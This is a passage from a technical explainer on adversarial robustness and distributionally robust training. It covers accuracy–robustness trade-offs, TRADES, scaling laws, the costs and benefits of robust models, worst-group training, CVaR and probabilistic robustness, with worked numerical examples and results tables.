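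Rounding is simple, but robustness can require far more complexity. In a second construction, the label is the result of a very hard calculation on a string of bits, and one additional feature contains a faint signal that encodes the result. An ordinary classifier reads the signal and is always right. An adversary can erase it, so a robust classifier has to do the calculation, which takes time exponential in the length of the string. Nakkiran says such a task is unlikely to occur in nature. He also assumes that robust classifiers for images exist, because people seem to be robust. His results show that an overly simple network could cause the trade-off seen in practice, but not whether it does. Larger networks have so far reduced the loss of accuracy without removing it.

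### How many more examples robustness needs

Even where a simple robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data. Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a task in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 5. In one class, each feature has a mean of 1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. A learner multiplies each training example by its label (1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

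Trained on a single example, this classifier gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right, but almost none if an adversary can move every feature by 0.5. With 25 examples, it withstands nearly every attack. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, and the errors they cause largely cancel on an ordinary input. They don't cancel under attack, because the adversary moves each feature in whichever direction does damage, so large random weights help it as much as meaningful ones. Withstanding the attack therefore takes enough examples to average out the noise in the weights.

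Schmidt and colleagues' result applies to every learning method and allows the noise to grow with the number of features. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates the gap between ordinary and robust learning as growing with √*d*/log *d*. It also proves that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √*d* can close the gap, which makes the extra data cheaper to collect. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack falls on test pictures while it rises on training pictures, which fits the idea that robust training is short of data.

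Nakkiran summarises two further results by Bubeck and colleagues. Under reasonable assumptions, robust learning needs at most polynomially more examples than ordinary learning. However, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some tasks have a robust classifier that the data determine but no efficient algorithm can find.

### Two theorems from 2026

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study how far robustness moves the decision boundary when the classifier can be arbitrarily complex. They compare the best robust classifier for attacks of size ε with the classifier that makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs. The two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart if the second classifier's boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε apart if it is smooth.

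Their assumptions are almost the opposite of Yang and colleagues'. There are two classes, the data fill the whole space, and at the boundary one class overtakes the other at a definite rate. Tsipras and colleagues' task falls outside the theorem because its strong feature takes only two values. The result is also about how far the boundary moves, and a small move through a region dense with data can still change many answers.

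In the smooth case the constant generally grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, *d*, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so at ε = 8/255 the bound may be too loose to be informative. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, the setting in which Raghunathan and colleagues had studied the trade-off. It requires at least on the order of (1/ε)<sup>1.5*d*</sup> examples, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with more than 6,000 digits. Real networks evidently learn something useful from far fewer, so the theorem must not account for structure in real pictures.

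*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind language models. The model reads labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies a further example without changing its parameters. After adversarial training on many tasks, it approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks from the same family, even though the examples it reads are unaltered. But even with unlimited tasks and examples, its clean accuracy can be lower than after ordinary training.

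The best robust classifier is less accurate on average because it weights features differently from the best ordinary classifier. When the noise in different features is independent, the ordinary classifier gives each feature a weight of μ/λ, where μ is the feature's mean and λ its variance. The robust classifier uses μ/(λ + τ), where τ grows with the size of the attack. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. The second feature's mean is small, but the feature varies so little that the ordinary classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first. Against an attack of Euclidean length 0.51, τ is 1 and the robust classifier gives the first feature five times the weight of the second.

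| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | about 0% |
| Robust | 84.6% | 69.1% |

If every feature had the same variance, τ would shrink all the weights by the same factor. Both classifiers would then give the same answers, and there would be no trade-off. This is true of Schmidt and colleagues' task, where the only drawback of robustness is that it requires more data. Kumano also finds that robust prediction needs more data. To come equally close to the best achievable accuracy, ordinary prediction needs one labelled example, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √*d*.

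Kumano proves all this for data from bell-shaped distributions with the same means and variances across tasks. Experiments with more standard transformers on photographs showed the same pattern. On two-class problems from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. The trade-off was much better on Caltech-256, where clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points and robust accuracy rose by 38.6 points.

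### The gap on the public leaderboard

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) adds that comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its baselines, taken from published results, include the best and the median ordinary model for each dataset, the best ordinary model available in the year the robust one came out, and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

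| Pictures and attack | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture | Exact matches only | Top ten, gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The ten models with the highest robust accuracy (the "top ten") were still 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate than the median ordinary model trained without extra data, depending on the dataset and attack.

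The best ordinary model gets 0.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, while the ten most robust models get 6.35% wrong on average. That gap of 5.9 points means the robust models make nearly 13 times as many errors.

The best ordinary model is a relevant baseline for someone choosing a classifier to deploy, since they could pick any model. But the gap to that model overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and some of them trained on huge additional datasets. The architecture comparison comes closer to isolating the effect, but 94 of the 184 models with a match have only a related architecture as their baseline. For example, the most robust network in the Euclidean category scores 0.17 points above its baseline, but the baseline is a smaller network, so this is hardly evidence that robustness didn't reduce accuracy. All 30 ImageNet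 matches are exact, but Bunzel took their baselines from older training recipes, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Robust models have been catching up with ordinary ones in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, their mean clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

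In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES that lets a developer decide how much accuracy to exchange for robustness. They started by splitting the errors under attack into two parts. Some pictures are wrong even without an attack, and others are right until the adversary changes them. For Madry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, these shares are 12.7% and 41.5%. TRADES has a term for each:

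L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for picture x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are the same. The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered picture. The second rewards giving the same answer after the attack, whether or not that answer is right. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

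Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct class a probability of 90% on an unaltered picture and 60% under attack. Network B gives it 80% and 70%.

| Network | First term | KL | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 0.226 | **0.219** | 1.237 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.236 | **0.352** |

Training favors A when β is small and B when β is above about 0.59. As β approaches zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training. With an extremely large β, a network could do well in training by giving every picture the same probabilities, which makes the second term zero but the classifier useless. The developer has to choose β by judging how much accuracy to give up for protection against attacks, which depends on how often attacks will happen.

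Other methods try to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* focuses on training pictures very close to a decision boundary, where a tenth of the usual perturbation is enough to change the network's answer. Weakening the training attack on only these pictures hardly changed robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on all the other pictures badly damaged robustness. One possible explanation is that the network could not have learned to withstand full attacks on the borderline pictures, so training on those attacks distorted the boundary without making the network more robust. The paper's method gives borderline pictures a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also creates two altered versions of each picture, attacks both, and trains the network to answer a blend of the two with a blend of its answers.

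A developer can also combine an ordinary network with a robust one, for example by averaging their class probabilities with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose that, on an unaltered picture, the ordinary network gives the right class 99% and a wrong class 1%, while the robust network gives them 40% and 45%. In the mixture, the right class leads by 0.4 × 98 − 0.6 × 5, or about 36 points. Under attack, the ordinary network may be completely wrong, which gives the wrong class an advantage of up to 40 points. The mixture is still right if the right class leads by more than about 67 points in the robust network, because 0.6 × 67 is about 40.

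Mixing therefore works if the robust network has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues' MixedNUTS (2024) combines the two networks with a nonlinear formula and needs no further training, but both networks have to process every picture. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared under per-pixel attacks, it has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points.

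### What more data and computation buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is presumably below eleven because the attack steps don't require computing how to change the parameters. Robust networks also tend to be larger and to need many more images, which multiplies the computation again.

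CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers add millions from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, using TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup> + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. With poor pictures, the fitted curves favoured putting most of any extra computation into a larger network, because more bad data helped little. With good ones, they favoured increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

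These formulas suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same computation and more pictures. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the larger network. They also found that halving the size of a network, and training it for longer to compensate, should need only about 10% more computation, and the smaller network then takes less computation each time it is used.

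One network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record, and 93.7% on clean images. Its training processed 500 million images and used more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

Matching human performance by scaling these methods further looks impractical. Even with perfect generated pictures, the formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching humans would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. That is around a billion times the computation of the study's largest run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This prediction extends far beyond the data, so it could be badly wrong, and a better training method would change it. The 75.28% on the leaderboard, for instance, comes from modifying a robust network after training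 rather than from scaling it up.

The 90% ceiling may also come mostly from the attacked pictures rather than the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. The average person got about 64% right, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

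They judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that an attack of at most 8 levels per pixel had left no recognisable example of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the picture look like a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

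The study is small, and its three participants were all members of the research team. They also saw only pictures designed to fool the network, so the test doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. Still, it exposes a weakness in the argument from separated classes. Even if every horse in CIFAR-10 is at least 54 levels away from every deer, a horse altered by 8 levels may no longer look like a horse. For roughly 7% of the test pictures, the standard perturbation set includes changes that alter the right answer, which it is supposed to exclude. The researchers found early signs that attacks used in training create such pictures too. If so, some of the lost clean accuracy may come from training networks on wrong labels.

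### When the cost is worth paying

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for robust models. Like Goodfellow, they calculate how common attacks must be for a robust model to pay off, but they also put a price on each kind of error. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c<sub>n</sub> and a successful attack costs c<sub>a</sub>. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as without one. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is better when

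*p* · c<sub>a</sub> · (A − z) > (1 − *p*) · c<sub>n</sub> · z.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this condition simplifies to *p*A > z. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model is the better choice only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The average robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* is 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of similar design, so it would be worth using only if at least 8% of inputs were attacks. Real robust models also fail against many attacks. At the leaderboard's average robust accuracy of 53%, the threshold rises to about 12%.

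Training costs raise the share of inputs that must be attacks for a robust model to be worthwhile. Suppose 10% of inputs are attacks, every error costs $1, and the robust model is as good as Raff and colleagues assume. The robust model then saves 1.9 cents per input, so $50,000 of extra training pays for itself after 2.6 million inputs. If only 5% are attacks, the training never pays for itself. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. That seems high compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of nine times for each training step, but Raff and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the figure.

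They also think attacks on the average company are rare. An attacker with full knowledge of a model has usually broken into the company's systems already and has easier ways to do harm. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more simply edit the patient's record. In one evaluation they cite, attackers with only partial knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time in realistic conditions.

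A company can also defend a system without making the model itself more robust. It can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query the model, add rules written by people, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues point out that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better safeguard than a more robust face recogniser.

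Raff and colleagues' argument is weaker when a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. A bank can often recover money from a borrower it approved by mistake, but not from a criminal who has moved the money abroad. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 8% of inputs to about one in 1,150. They therefore recommend robust models for banks, governments and their suppliers, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

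Robustness also matters more when attackers can take the product apart. The antivirus company Cylance sold software that ran on customers' computers. Researchers found which pieces of text its detector treated as signs of a harmless file, and got malware past the detector by adding them. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in that case. They expect attacks on models to become more common as companies close the easier routes, and advise companies to plan for robustness in the long run.

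The hardest number to find is *p*. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If 1,000 checks turn up no attacks, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which is well under a threshold of 8% but could still be above a threshold of one in 1,150. Ruling that out would take about 3,500 checks with no attacks found, done by people who can recognise one. The sample also covers only past predictions, and the rate could rise later because an attacker who finds an input that works can send it as often as they like.

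## Objectives between the average and the worst case

A company that finds no attacks in a random sample of its predictions has learned a likely range for the attack rate, but not the exact figure. An average-case objective needs a single figure for that rate, while a worst-case objective ignores the evidence altogether. Distributionally robust optimisation can use the range. The designer states a family F of probability distributions that might be right, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

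min over θ of max over P in F of E[ L(θ, c) ], with c drawn from P.

If F contains only one distribution, the adversary has no choice, and the objective is the ordinary average-case one. If F contains every distribution over the uncertainty set, the adversary can put all the probability on the most damaging condition, so the objective is the pure worst case.

The carmaker with three sign-reading systems can use families of distributions that lie between the average and the worst case. Suppose rain and fog keep their usual shares and any extra snow displaces clear weather. The table gives the average number of missed signs per hundred under the worst distribution in each family.

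| What the carmaker assumes about snow | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | **4.3** | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Between 5% and 10% | 6.3 | **5.3** | 8.3 |
| Between 5% and 40% | 18.0 | 10.1 | **8.9** |
| Any mix of weather at all | 40 | 19 | **10** |

Design B is the best choice with a range of 5% to 10%, although it is not the best on the original forecast or in the worst weather. The carmaker needs only a rough upper limit on snow to choose it.

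### Where the family comes from

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor ordering stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A designer needs little information to define a family of distributions this way, but the family can include implausible ones. If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it might follow a bell curve, or it might be exactly 80 on half of the days and 120 on the others. A newsvendor with years of sales records could safely rule out the second possibility.

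More recent methods consider every distribution within a set distance of the distribution of the recorded data. The designer has to choose this distance, which determines how cautious the design is. The designer can also shrink it as more data arrive, so that the objective gradually becomes the ordinary average.

Kuhn and colleagues also point to evidence that people dislike unknown odds. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the second might offer better odds. Judging each option by the worst distribution in a family leads to the same preference. That may explain why the approach appeals to people, but it is weak evidence that they should use it.

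### Moving the data within a budget

The Wasserstein distance is a common measure of the distance between two distributions. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work depends on how much sand moves and how far. A Wasserstein ball is the family of all distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution. It includes distributions with pictures that nobody has collected yet, unlike a family that only makes existing examples more or less common.

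An adversary limited to an average squared distance of 0.01 from the original pictures can move every picture by 0.1, or move one picture in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest alone. This freedom makes it more dangerous than the usual adversary, which has the same limit for every picture. For example, if three pictures are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 away from a wrong answer, an adversary limited to 0.1 per picture can change only the first answer. An adversary limited to an average squared distance of 0.01, or 0.03 in total, can change the first two, because their squared distances add up to about 0.017.

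Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explain that training against a Wasserstein ball becomes ordinary adversarial training if the distance between distributions is the largest movement of any picture instead of the average movement. They also point out that researchers who had used the stronger adversary, which is limited only in its average movement, to justify their training methods had tested the resulting networks only against the weaker one, which is limited on every picture.

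Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is usually intractable for a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a price. For each training example z₀, the adversary solves

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ L(θ, z) − γ · cost(z, z₀) ],

where γ is the price of each unit of movement. H-infinity control charges its adversary for disturbances in the same way. The trainer updates the parameters at the altered example, as in ordinary adversarial training.

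A large enough penalty on moving the input makes the adversary's problem easy. Suppose moving an input by d changes the loss to 1 + sin(2d), which has many peaks, and the adversary's payoff is this loss minus a penalty of γd². With γ = 0.1, a search that starts at d = −2 climbs to a peak where the payoff is 1.47 and misses the best one, at 1.94. With γ = 3, the penalty curves the payoff downward more sharply than the loss can curve it upward, so there is only one peak and any careful uphill search finds it. The adversary then moves the input by 0.28 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.53.

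This works only if the loss has a limit on how sharply it can curve upward. ReLU networks have no such limit because of their kinks, so Sinha and colleagues use smoother functions. The easy case also covers only small perturbations, because a high penalty discourages large ones.

The price leads directly to a guarantee. By the definition of φ, the loss at any altered input is at most φ(z₀) plus γ times the cost of getting there. Averaging over all inputs gives

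expected loss under any distribution within distance r ≤ γr + average of φ.

In the example with γ = 3, φ is about 1.30. For r = 0.08, the bound is 1.54, which matches the true worst case to two decimal places. For r = 0.25, the bound is 2.05, while the true worst case is 1.84. The bound is therefore tightest for the amount of movement the adversary chose in training.

Sinha and colleagues extend the guarantee from the training examples to new data by adding an error term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. They acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and leave it out when they plot their guarantees. The guarantee also applies to an average over the population, so it can't certify the answer for any particular picture.

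On MNIST, training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, and the adversary's objective had a single peak for 98% of the training examples. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed above 99%. The network did at least as well as networks trained with other adversarial methods against small attacks, but worse against large ones.

### Worst-group training

The adversary can also leave every example unchanged and alter only how common each group is. Worst-group training, or group DRO, minimises

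max over groups g of E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

This covers every possible mix of the groups, because the most damaging mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical reason to want this protection. Suppose patients are grouped by which tests their doctors ordered. The training data reflect how often doctors ordered each combination in the past, and medical practice may change.

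Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data. Model 1 has error rates of 2% and 40% on the two groups, so its average error is 3.9%. Model 2 has error rates of 5% and 10%, for an average of 5.25%. Average-case training selects model 1, while worst-group training selects model 2. Model 2 cuts the worst group's error to a quarter but makes 1.35 more errors per hundred inputs overall. If the smaller group grows beyond about 9% of inputs, model 2 also has the lower average error.

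In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on three tasks. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird against land. In CelebA, a network predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and blond men are the smallest group. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a network can learn to rely on them.

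At first, worst-group training made little difference on two of the three tasks. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest group, so the loss is close to zero under both objectives and the adversary has no high-loss group to choose. The failures appear only on new examples. Worst-group training made a larger difference when combined with regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual or stopped training early.

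| Task and regularisation | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, worst-group | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, heavy penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, heavy penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
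| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

When a network can't fit every training example, ordinary training concentrates the errors in the smallest group, because that group contributes least to the average loss. This is why regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy on the two image tasks. Worst-group training spreads the errors more evenly. On MultiNLI, the heavy penalty did not help, and only early stopping worked.

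Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the heavy penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. The extra term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for one of 3,500, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

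### Rebalancing the data instead

Much of this improvement is possible without an adversary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared worst-group training with two alternatives. One samples the groups equally often. The other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 pictures in total for Waterbirds. They added a fourth task, detecting toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

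| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Worst-group training | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Worst-group training has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, discarding examples does slightly better on average, and each pass through the data takes about a seventh as long.

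Ordinary training also does far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues', with 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 60.0%. One likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues used the worst group's accuracy on held-out data to choose the training settings and when to stop. When they used average accuracy instead, the mean fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 14.9 for worst-group training. A developer with few group labels should therefore probably use them for the held-out data first.

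Equal sampling minimises the plain average loss over the groups, so the model can still do badly on an unusually hard group. However, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that models with higher accuracy averaged equally over groups also tend to have higher accuracy on the worst group.

The advantage of worst-group training can be much larger on other data. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an income-prediction task where accuracy on the worst group was 8% after ordinary training and 56% after worst-group training. Distributionally robust training that ignored the groups reached only 3%, so training against a badly chosen family of distributions can be worse than ordinary training.

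### When the groups are wrong or unknown

Worst-group training protects against changes in group sizes but not against changes within the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests in which the make-up of the smallest group changed, for instance to different species of bird. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of PDE, an earlier method, dropped by about 34.7%. A natural remedy is to let the adversary also alter the data within each group. This raised worst-group accuracy on the income task from 56% to 61%, though the results varied by several points between runs.

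Developers often don't have group labels. For models that make predictions from tables of data, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proposes a method that can estimate the groups. Its mean worst-group accuracy over five datasets was 72.6% with estimated groups, close to the 73.7% it reached with true ones. Standard worst-group training with the true groups reached 71.8%.

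Groups can also change during training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematical problems, which they grouped by how often at least one of eight recent attempts had succeeded. An adversary then gave more weight to the groups with the highest average loss, using a method related to the Hedge algorithm. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to ordinary training. The adversary is used here to focus training on problems the model can still learn from, not to guarantee performance on the hardest group.

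How much the data will shift also affects which objective is better. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares methods as the test data move further from the training data. With no shift, ordinary training gave 78.5% accuracy and distributionally robust training gave 77.5%. The robust method was already slightly ahead at about a third of the largest shift, and at the largest shift it gave 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for ordinary training.

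### Averaging over the worst cases

A designer who can't name any groups can still concentrate on the cases with the highest losses. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose ten equally likely cases have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The ordinary average is 2. The CVaR for the worst 20% is 6.5, the average of 5 and 8, and the CVaR for the worst 10% is 8. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst-case loss.

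Sorting the losses is awkward during training because the order changes with every update. Trainers can use an equivalent formula, which *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives in this form, with 1 − β in place of α:

CVaR = min over η of ( η + E[ max(loss − η, 0) ] / α ).

The best η is a threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest. In the example with α = 0.2, if η = 5, only the case with a loss of 8 exceeds the threshold. The excess is 3, so the formula gives 5 + (3/10)/0.2 = 6.5, as before. A computer can adjust η in small steps along with the model.

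CVaR is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Its adversary can make any case up to 1/α times as common as it really is. With α = 0.2 and ten equally likely cases, the adversary can make the two worst cases five times as common, so that they account for all the probability.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to make harmful answers rarer. Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences, and some also limit the average harm. But a limit on the average lets very safe answers offset a terrible one. If 99 answers have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 10, the average is 0.1, the same as for 100 answers that each score 0.1. The CVaR for the worst 1% is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

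The right α depends on the use, since a model that gives medical advice needs more caution than one that writes fiction. Liu and colleagues therefore train a single model that takes α as an input, which the user sets when asking a question. In their tests it performed about as well as separate models trained for each value of α. But their objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and averages over prompts, so it gives no special weight to a rare prompt that reliably produces harm.

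### Withstanding most perturbations

The same idea applies to small changes to a picture. Adversarial training counts a picture as a failure if even one allowed perturbation changes the answer. Probabilistic robustness tolerates a small share α of them:

min over θ of the share of examples for which Pr[ wrong answer at x + δ ] > α,

where δ is a random perturbation from the set S. Engineers who require a constraint to hold with high probability make the same compromise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train for it by drawing random perturbations of each picture and minimising the CVaR of their losses.

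They prove that when two classes form bell-shaped clouds, this barely raises the error rate in many dimensions. For any α above zero, the excess over the best possible error rate shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, because random perturbations rarely point in the harmful direction. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the perturbations of length up to ε move a picture toward the other class by less than about 0.04ε. A classifier needs only a small margin to withstand those, but has to guard against the full ε to withstand every perturbation.

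On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Withstands 99% of random changes | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistic method keeps nearly all the clean accuracy and withstands random changes best, but the last column shows a problem for security. An attacker looks for the share of perturbations that the objective allows the network to get wrong, and can find them in a few steps by using gradients. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network and tries 100 random changes to a picture has a 63% chance of success if 1% of such changes work. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for random faults, such as noise in a camera sensor.

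A larger comparison questions whether a separate method is needed even for random changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually beats the probabilistic methods on their own measure. But they count only the pictures that a network gets right before any change. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures that a network gets right both before the change and after 99% of random changes. This can reverse the order, as it does for these CIFAR-10 networks and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, or just under 8/255:

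| Training | Clean accuracy | Withstands 99%, share of correct pictures | Withstands 99%, share of all pictures | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | about 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified pictures because a network that reliably gives the wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is a fair reason not to count such pictures as successes, but leaving them out altogether hides the main drawback of adversarial training. Someone choosing a classifier for a noisy camera would do best here with the robust method that takes the least computation, which adds random noise to the training pictures.

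Adversarial training has an advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. With random changes four times as large as those in the table, the PGD network gave the right answer for about 80% of the altered pictures, compared with 66% for the network trained on noise. Training with CVaR was also slower, at 61 seconds per pass through the data against 30 for PGD, because it has to test many random changes to each picture.

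### Choosing a distribution over perturbations

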